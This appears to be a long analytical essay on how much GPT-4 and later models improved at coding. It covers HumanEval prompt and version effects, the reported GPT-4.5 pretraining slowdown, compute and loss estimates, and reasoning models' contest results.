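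Comparing scores by problem date revealed contamination in some models. One of DeepSeek's models, released in September 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Jain and colleagues therefore used only the 349 problems from September 2023 onwards for the main comparison. All of these appeared about two years after the training cutoff of the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To reduce the effect of luck, they sampled ten answers per problem and averaged the results.

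GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo beat every other model except Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus by a large margin. GPT-3.5 ranked near the bottom of the closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, which came close to GPT-3.5 or beat it on the easy problems, solved 23.6% of the whole set. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 40%, or 16.2 points more, so GPT-3.5 was probably around 15 points behind GPT-4 Turbo. The gap between GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 was smaller, because Turbo was better at writing code than the original.

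Jain and colleagues also compared each model's score on the easy new problems with its score on HumanEval+. Many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but badly on the new problems. A small DeepSeek model, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the new problems. Such a gap suggests that a model has learned to do HumanEval-style exercises without becoming equally good at programming in general. The closed models, including OpenAI's, scored about the same on both. This is good evidence that HumanEval was a fair guide to how the GPT models would do on other easy problems, even though its questions were public.

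### Prompts and model versions

OpenAI's launch scores on HumanEval, 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, turned out to be low. By the end of May 2023, users had reported about 74% for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4 without training or altering the models.

One reason was how users sent the problem to the model. OpenAI's chat interface sends each request as a message in a conversation, whereas a completion interface gives the model a text to continue. HumanEval problems are unfinished functions, so they suit a completion interface better. One user measured about 46% for GPT-3.5 through the chat interface, and another got 74% through Microsoft's completion interface. For GPT-4, one user got about 73% and another got 85% with a different prompt.

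The gap between the two models depends heavily on which of these scores are compared. GPT-3.5's best score is one point above GPT-4's lower one, while its worst is 39 points below GPT-4's best. A fair comparison needs the same prompt and the same testing software for both models.

Several researchers compared the two models under the same conditions. Li and Murr (2024), in *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023*, ran both through the same program and got 72.2% for GPT-3.5 and 82.7% for GPT-4. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, gave both models the same prompt, which included a few example tests for every problem, and averaged five runs. They tested the versions from early 2024, then repeated the tests with the versions from June 2023, because the newer ones had had more opportunity to train on HumanEval.

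| HumanEval comparison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at launch | 48.1% | 67.0% | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, original tests | 73.2% | 88.4% | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, HumanEval+ | 63.4% | 76.2% | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Li and Murr | 72.2% | 82.7% | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, June 2023 versions | 75.2% | 86.5% | 11.3 | 2.1 |
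| Kapoor and colleagues, early 2024 versions | 73.9% | 89.6% | 15.7 | 3.0 |

Every outside comparison found a smaller gap in percentage points than OpenAI did, mostly because both models scored higher, which left GPT-4 less room to improve on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's odds ratio of 2.2 is in the middle of the range for these comparisons.

With only 164 problems, the differences between the rows may be partly luck, but GPT-4's lead is more certain. In the five runs with the June 2023 versions, GPT-3.5 never scored above 76.2% and GPT-4 never below 84.8%. The last row reflects later updates that widened the gap. Between June 2023 and early 2024, GPT-4 gained three points and GPT-3.5 lost one, so that row is a poor guide to the models of March 2023.

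Li and Murr's results also suggest that the GPT-3.5 model OpenAI used at launch was code-davinci-002. Their table, which includes some scores from earlier papers, gives that model 48.2%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. It gives 30.5% for text-davinci-002, 59.1% for text-davinci-003 and 72.2% for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. All four count as GPT-3.5 models, so the range within GPT-3.5 is 42 points, more than twice the gap OpenAI reported between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

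If OpenAI used code-davinci-002, its comparison was still reasonable, because the GPT-4 score also came from a model without the later tuning for conversation. But users in March 2023 could already choose a GPT-3.5 model that scored above 70% with a suitable prompt, so for them GPT-4 was an improvement of 10 to 15 points.

### Repeated attempts

A user can also raise a model's score by letting it try again. Kapoor and colleagues ran the model's program on the example tests in the problem description and asked for a new program if it failed, up to five times. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, this raised the score from 86.5% to 88.8%. Increasing the randomness of the later attempts, so that the model didn't keep writing the same program, raised it to 90.6%.

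These four extra points equal more than a third of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in the same setup. Kapoor and colleagues used the result to criticise elaborate coding agents, which did no better than simple retries and sometimes cost far more. The result also matters for comparisons between models, because if only one model gets retries, part of the difference in scores comes from the retries.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't test simple retries with GPT-3.5, but they ran both models with LDB, a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and further attempts) that runs the model's program step by step to help it find errors. With the June 2023 versions, LDB raised GPT-3.5 from 75.2% to 82.1% and GPT-4 from 86.5% to 91.2%. GPT-3.5 with LDB still scored below GPT-4 without it. LDB narrowed the gap between the models from 11 percentage points to 9, but GPT-4's odds of solving a problem rose from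 2.1 to 2.3 times those of GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5's high score with CodeT had suggested that part of GPT-4's lead was greater reliability, and Liu and colleagues' results support this. With ten attempts per problem, ChatGPT solved 88.6% of HumanEval, the same as GPT-4 with one attempt. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT solved 82.1% with ten attempts, and GPT-4 solved 76.2% with one.

But GPT-4 gained from more attempts too. When Li and Murr allowed ten, GPT-3.5 solved 89.0% of the problems (all but 18) and GPT-4 solved 95.7% (all but seven). If reliability had been the only difference between the models, their scores should have been much closer. GPT-4 could also solve some problems that GPT-3.5 was very unlikely to solve.

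Ten attempts with GPT-3.5 would also have been much cheaper than one with GPT-4. At April 2024 prices, running the June 2023 versions on all 164 problems cost Kapoor and colleagues $0.04 for GPT-3.5 and $2.94 for GPT-4. But a programmer without the benchmark's hidden tests would have to pick out the correct program from the ten, so the ten-attempt score is an upper limit on how many problems GPT-3.5 could solve in practice with ten attempts.

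### Which part of the gain was real

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on short, clearly specified problems held on LeetCode problems from after the cutoff, on LiveCodeBench and under much stricter marking. In the fair comparisons on HumanEval, GPT-4's odds of success were roughly two to three times those of GPT-3.5. At those odds, GPT-4 would solve a problem about 67% to 75% of the time if GPT-3.5 solved it half the time.

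The scores on old contest problems were inflated, and GPT-4's lead on them probably was too. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by ten points on Codeforces problems from before September 2021, but by only three on newer ones. The smaller lead doesn't show that GPT-4 had hardly improved, because neither model could solve most of the new problems. However, the results on those problems do show that GPT-4 was still a weak contest programmer in 2023, as its launch rating of 392 had already indicated.

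Contamination and weak tests explain little of the 18.9-point gain on HumanEval, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI chose for the comparison. GPT-3.5's score rose by 24 points between code-davinci-002 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, partly because of better prompts and partly because OpenAI changed the model. OpenAI has not disclosed how much additional compute those changes took. If they took little, tuning and prompting could raise a HumanEval score by more than the whole step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that step would not be a direct measure of what scaling can do.

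## The reported slowdown from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

The best historical case for a limit on pretraining comes from the two years after GPT-4's release. At first, rival developers caught up with GPT-4 but did not clearly pass it. Then journalists reported that OpenAI's next large model had disappointed the company's staff. When OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, cheaper models trained to reason beat it on several coding tests.

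### HumanEval fills up

By early 2024, HumanEval scores had little room left to rise. Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6% for the version of GPT-4 available then, which left about 17 of the 164 problems unsolved. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, scored 99%, missing about two problems.

Those last nine points are only half of the 18.9-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that OpenAI reported at launch. But the odds of solving a problem rose more than elevenfold, from 8.6 to 99, compared with 2.2-fold for the launch scores. Memorisation may explain some of that increase, since HumanEval's problems had been public for almost four years by then.

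The test also became too coarse to rank the top models. When two models each solve about 90% of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so a model at 92% and another at 88% could easily be equally good. A chart of the top HumanEval scores would have flattened in these years even if coding ability had grown as fast as before.

### Marcus's argument for diminishing returns

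In April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that progress was slowing. He was replying to the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had written that the models' capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind this figure had instead measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That amount had halved about every eight months, which makes models more efficient but not necessarily more capable.

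Marcus then plotted scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. GPT-3 was far ahead of GPT-2 and GPT-4 far ahead of GPT-3, but the newest GPT-4 Turbo was only slightly ahead of GPT-4. He acknowledged the objection that GPT-4 had already scored about 86% and the maximum is 100%. He suspected that the practical ceiling might be 95% and that the models had not reached it. OpenAI's o3 later scored 93%, which confirmed that there was still room to improve. But GPT-4 was at most nine points below his ceiling, so no new model, however good, could have repeated the earlier jumps.

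To get around this, Marcus turned to Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four hidden groups. He estimated that bright people score 90% or more, and no model came close. GPT-4 was well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo were only modestly ahead of GPT-4. Because the models still had plenty of room to improve, a benchmark ceiling can't explain the smaller gain, which makes this better evidence than the MMLU chart. Marcus added that five to seven recent models were about level with GPT-4 and none was decisively ahead. He also said that models still made things up and committed stupid errors.

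But Marcus had no larger model to test. The blogger tmychow observes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models across the industry in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Developers who use about as much compute as OpenAI used on GPT-4 should end up near GPT-4's level, so the scaling laws would predict the many similar models that Marcus described.

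Marcus also compared unequal periods, since GPT-4 Turbo came about a year after GPT-4, and GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3. Neither of his charts measured programming, where Jain and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo better than the original GPT-4. He had reasonable evidence that released models had improved slowly for a year, at least at word puzzles, but the effect of a much larger pretraining run was still unknown.

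### The Orion reports

The first report of the slowdown came in November 2024. *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati in The Information, reported that large language models seemed to be improving more slowly, that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate, and that Google was making changes after similar difficulties.

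OpenAI's next large model was codenamed Orion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* relays a report that Orion improved on GPT-4 by notably less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was reportedly better at language but did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming. Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?* attributes the account to anonymous OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed that Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5.

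The wide coverage made the story look better supported than it was, because these outlets were all repeating The Information's sources. The reports gave no coding scores and no figure for Orion's training compute, so readers could not tell how large an improvement to expect. GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase that would be hard for any successor to match. Epoch AI estimates that the main training run for GPT-4.5 ended around September 2024. OpenAI then had about five months for further training before the release, so the employees may have been describing an unfinished model. Still, their account of its coding ability turned out to be roughly right.

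### GPT-4.5's coding scores

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It scaled up pretraining with more compute and data, and also changed the model's design and training algorithm. The model had no reasoning training, and Altman warned in a launch message, which thezvi's *On GPT-4.5* reproduces, that it "won't crush benchmarks". Of the public releases at the time, it came closest to testing what pretraining alone could still add.

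OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the company's main model since May 2024, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its highest setting. The first coding test, SWE-bench Verified, uses real problems reported in open-source software projects. A model must change the project's code to pass tests the model can't see. SWE-Lancer Diamond consists of freelance programming jobs worth $500,800 in total.

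| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, but by less in coding than in science or mathematics. Its odds of success were 1.4 times those of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 times on SWE-Lancer, compared with 2.2 times on GPQA and 5.7 times on AIME. OpenAI used 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the 7.3-point gain on that benchmark is about 2.4 standard errors and is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

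On SWE-Lancer, GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as the reasoning model o3-mini but lower than deep research, an OpenAI agent built on the reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) gave separate results for two kinds of job in GPT-4.5's system card, a document on the model's testing and safety. GPT-4.5 completed 20% of the jobs that involved writing code and got 44% right when the job was to pick the best of several proposals by human programmers. It earned most of its money, $144,500 of $186,125, by choosing proposals. Deep research completed 46% of the writing jobs and 51% of the choosing jobs.

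On other coding tests in the system card, GPT-4.5 was mostly behind:

- It scored 79% on 18 coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews, level with deep research but below o3-mini.
- When the task was to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's employees had made, it was 35 points behind deep research.
- It scored 40% on a set of longer tasks in a terminal, such as setting up a server, and was 38 points behind deep research.

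A version of GPT-4.5 from before the final safety training scored 25% on the terminal tasks. Training after the main run seems to have raised that score by 15 points, twice GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was its largest model but "not a frontier model".

Less than two months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI surpassed its score with GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model trained with coding in mind but without any reasoning training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly 17 points above GPT-4.5. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

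### How much more compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. In the system card, it wrote that the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Efficiency normally means how much a developer gets from each unit of compute. On that reading, OpenAI's newer methods could have matched GPT-4 with a tenth of its compute. The figure would then not indicate how much compute GPT-4.5 used, though it is easy to misread as meaning that the training run was ten times as large.

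A better estimate starts from the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual for such training. If the run achieved 40% of that speed, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges give about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The low ends of both ranges give 6 times GPT-4's compute, and the high ends give 27 times.

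The thirteenfold step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is much smaller than the roughly seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but larger than the estimated eightfold step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### The dispute over the size of the step

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, treats progress from pretraining as stalled. Several readers challenged this, and he replied on 29 October 2025 that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had seemed to amount to climbing about half of one benchmark. People were astonished when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, and researchers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure it, but he saw nothing like that for GPT-4.5. He also cited leaks about OpenAI's disappointment and noted that the company barely announced the model and soon shelved it.

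Ord saw no reason to doubt that GPT-4.5's loss was on the trend predicted by scaling laws, but he thought lower loss had become less useful. He imagined a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. It would keep getting better at predicting text without becoming much more capable. He argued that since models at GPT-4's level had already trained on most of the world's books, adding more internet forum comments might do just as little.

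Sharmake, one of Ord's critics, replied that GPT-4.5 had used only about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas people remembered the effect of hundredfold increases. This is a good reply to anyone who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it doesn't answer Ord's comparison, because GPT-4 probably had a smaller compute advantage over GPT-3.5 than GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4. If OpenAI's methods had also become ten times as efficient, GPT-4.5 had the equivalent of more than a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which makes the modest reaction to it even harder to explain.

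The choice of baseline explains part of the reported slowdown. Another commenter quoted an argument by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, that GPT-4.5 is very impressive compared with the GPT-4 of March 2023 and looks weak only compared with newer models. By February 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, many versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, so users had already seen most of two years' progress in small steps. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they had compared it with a chatbot that was less than four months old.

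A commenter called Peter wrote that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as the original GPT-4 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but he gave no source. SWE-bench scores depend heavily on the scaffold, and scaffolds improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so pretraining alone can't be credited with a tenfold ratio. The available MMLU scores are closer to Ord's impression. GPT-4.5 scored 89.6% on the English questions, three points above the original GPT-4. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high, compared with 2.7 times for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 differently, and MMLU left little room for improvement, although o1 reached 92.3%.

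tmychow tried to settle whether GPT-4.5 was on trend by isolating the effect of compute. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because so little time separated them, tmychow assumed that they differed mainly in compute, fitted a curve of benchmark scores against it, and extended the curve to GPT-4.5. The model's scores were on the curve or above it.

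This is evidence against a sudden break in the returns to pretraining, but it has weaknesses. Meta made the two smallest models by cutting down a larger one and training them on larger models' outputs, so the models differed in more than compute. The largest used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the curve had to be extrapolated to about seven times that to reach GPT-4.5. A score above Meta's curve could also reflect better data or methods at OpenAI rather than the extra compute.

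The formula OpenAI used to forecast HumanEval performance allows another rough check for coding. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's compute between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make GPT-4.5's about 12 times as large. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 30.7% and GPT-4.5 scored 38%. If the formula's exponent k is 0.29, the value at which scale explains the whole HumanEval gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, 12 times the compute would raise GPT-4o's score to about 56%. If k is 0.1, where scale explains about a third of that gain, it would raise the score to 40%.

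The comparison is loose because exponents differ between benchmarks and GPT-4o may have had better post-training. Taken at face value, it suggests that scale contributed less to GPT-4's coding gain than many observers assumed in 2023. If so, GPT-4.5's results count against pretraining as a way to improve coding, but they don't suggest that returns had recently collapsed.

### Why OpenAI did not build on GPT-4.5

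Ord reasonably asked his critics why, if GPT-4.5 was a good model, OpenAI had not given it reasoning training, as it had done with smaller models. If the result would have been too slow or too expensive to run, he argued, that is itself a serious drawback of scaling up.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had a better use for its compute. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Reasoning training then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million if it also spent $2 million on reasoning training. With competitors gaining on it, OpenAI didn't have time to prepare the experiments and training data needed to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. These are rough outside estimates,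 and the reduction in pretraining varies by benchmark.

Competition was especially strong in coding. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. He calls this a big disaster from OpenAI's point of view. He also says OpenAI did not try a bigger run because it needed many of its chips to serve users and run experiments. He estimates that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months.

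GPT-4.5 therefore mostly shows that improving a model through pretraining alone is expensive. It used about 12 times GPT-4o's compute and scored 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, and training aimed at coding soon brought a larger gain at much lower cost. A developer in that position would stop enlarging its pretraining runs for a while even if each larger run still produced a better model.

### Epoch AI's comparison of GPT generations

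GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI reported that it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice GPT-4.5's score. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both.

Epoch AI could not use the same tests to compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 and GPT-4 with GPT-5. Before GPT-5 came out, models were already scoring near the maximum on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score, including HumanEval. Epoch AI instead chose tests that the AI community had cited widely in each period, especially those on which the older model had struggled. METR's estimates of the length of task a model can finish, which have no upper limit, show a similar pattern, with a 36-fold increase for GPT-4 and a 25-fold increase for GPT-5.

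Epoch AI described its choice of tests as subjective and its method as naive, since it only counted percentage points. For some tests it had no scores for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and used versions from June 2023 or April 2024, which probably makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 look smaller. The choice of tests has the opposite effect, because a test on which the old model did badly leaves plenty of room for the new one to improve, and tests tend to become popular when models are starting to make progress on them. Such a method would find a large step between almost any two generations, so it can't reliably show which step was bigger.

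The comparison is evidence against the idea that AI progress as a whole stalled after GPT-4. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 can't have come from a larger run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

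### Loss measurements from 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's pretraining by the scores of finished models. In November 2026, the company published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Since these are base models, reasoning training can't have affected the figures. Ord's nursery rhymes are also less of a worry here, because a model that predicts unseen code better has learned something relevant to programming.

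The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) read the data as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses against the models' release dates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

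Loss is logarithmic, so these numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities. The probability that a new model typically assigned to the correct next token rose, in relative terms, by about 2% a year in the slow period and about 17% a year in the fast period. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

The slowdown that people sensed in 2024 and 2025 was thus partly real, at least at OpenAI, but temporary. The chart alone can't show why it ended, because it plots loss against date rather than compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation based on public remarks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during that time, then fixed the problems and applied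 the accumulated research along with chips it had not yet fully used. This delay would explain the slow period, though gw presents the account as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact.

Research suggests that better data and model design can improve models without a larger training run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's best public training recipe with each year's best public data set, from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest models used 10^19 FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, and the tests were easy multiple-choice questions. The figures may therefore not hold for coding in large models.

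Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than half the central estimate for GPT-4.5. So GPT-4.5's coding was not held back by a limit on what a training run of that size could achieve.

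## Competition programming after models were trained to reason

OpenAI's models rose from the bottom of the Codeforces scale almost to the top in less than two years. GPT-4 was rated 392 in March 2023, below the 5th percentile of contestants, as GPT-3.5 had been. OpenAI's o3 later reached 2724, in the 99.8th percentile. Larger pretraining runs brought modest gains, but most of the improvement came after OpenAI began training models to reason at length with reinforcement learning and using far more computation for each answer.

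### From 392 to 2724

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings for every model after GPT-4 in this table.

| Model or system | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 392 | below 5th |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
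| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

GPT-4o had no reasoning training. o1-preview was an early release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, to prepare it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students.

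Much of the early progress was hard to see in percentiles. GPT-4o's rating was 416 points higher than GPT-4's but reached only the 11th percentile. The rating of o1-preview was another 450 points higher, which put it above more than half of all contestants. Some of the 416-point gain may reflect a change of method, because OpenAI used newer contests for GPT-4o, and about half of GPT-4's simulated contests had counted as zeros.

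### How OpenAI estimated the ratings

OpenAI simulated these contests instead of entering the models live. The 12 contests took place between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data ended. As a further check, OpenAI searched the training data for problems similar in meaning to those in the contests, which can catch rewordings that the search for copied text in GPT-4's data would have missed.

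The model could submit ten programs for each problem, and the problem counted as solved if one of them passed the full set of tests. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, which would favour a model that can work on every problem at once. OpenAI therefore gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Its total score in each contest determined its rank.

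OpenAI then looked for the rating that made those ranks most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes above B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

By this formula, o3 would finish above the best version of o1-ioi, rated 510 points lower, about 95% of the time. OpenAI checked that its method reproduced the known ratings of human contestants.

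The simulation gave the models one advantage, because they had ten tries against the full set of tests, while people only learn during a real contest whether a program passes a preliminary set. OpenAI replied that the preliminary tests are usually strong and that o3 rarely needed many tries. It also wrote that using o3's real thinking time would have raised the rating. The best human contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, while o3 solved 73 of 102, or 72%, across the 12 contests.

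### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model attempts each problem many times, and a computer runs its programs against tests. Training then makes the reasoning that led to passing programs more likely. People don't have to write example solutions or grade the reasoning.

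According to OpenAI, this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break problems into parts and try another approach when the first one failed. The model could also run its code while it worked. o3 often wrote two programs for one problem, a slow one simple enough to trust and a faster one to submit, and compared their outputs on small inputs. Human contestants use the same technique. OpenAI wrote that o3 learned it through reinforcement learning, without engineers building it in.

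### Many attempts and a way to choose

A model can also write many programs and submit only the most promising ones. For the IOI in 2024, OpenAI built an elaborate procedure around o1-ioi:

1. It split each problem into the subtasks that the IOI scores separately, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote further programs to produce random test inputs and to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the problem.
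3. The system ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs and grouped together those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtask and dropping each subtask once it was solved.

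o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. o1-ioi had written many correct programs that the procedure failed to pick out.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems with a much simpler method. For each problem, it sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, for a total score of 396. OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning could replace the hand-built procedure.

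But o3's Codeforces rating still depended heavily on sampling. For every problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function chose ten to submit. OpenAI published the number of correct programs for each problem. Based on those counts, submitting one random program per problem would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems, and submitting ten random programs would have solved about 62. The ten chosen by the scoring function solved 73. A perfect chooser would have solved 79, because o3 wrote no correct program for the other 23.

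On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of them first. The 2724 rating therefore reflects a model combined with a search that takes a lot of computation, and a programmer who asked o3 for one answer would have got weaker results.

### Scores and the logarithm of compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contains two charts of how o1's score rose with compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference, the computation a model uses to produce an answer. Both put compute on a logarithmic scale, and the score rises smoothly. Over the range shown, the relation is roughly

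score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds about the same number of points, b. The first ten points might cost a few thousand dollars and the last ten a few million. The relation must stop holding before the score reaches 100%.

The charts cover AIME, an American mathematics exam for school students, and neither of OpenAI's publications includes similar charts for Codeforces. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts to choose the answer. Going from one attempt to 1,000 added 19 points, or about six for each tenfold increase, though part of the gain came from the better method of choosing.

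The IOI scores allow a similar estimate for programming. Going from 50 random submissions per problem to 10,000 raised o1-ioi's score by 206 points. If the growth was logarithmic, each tenfold increase added about 90 points, and the selection procedure helped as much as making about four times as many random submissions. Two data points can't confirm that the growth was logarithmic, but they do show that the 206-point gain took 200 times as many submissions.

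### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, which would have put it in first place. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the problems in the same format as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. An OpenAI researcher told the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access.

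Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, enough for second place among the university teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes a method much like OpenAI's. Google trained Gemini by reinforcement learning on very hard programming problems. During the contest, several copies of the model proposed solutions, tested them and improved them using one another's attempts. Within half an hour, Gemini had solved a problem about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, which no university team solved. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted programs were correct but did not examine Google's system.

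OpenAI's perfect score needed two models. GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions.

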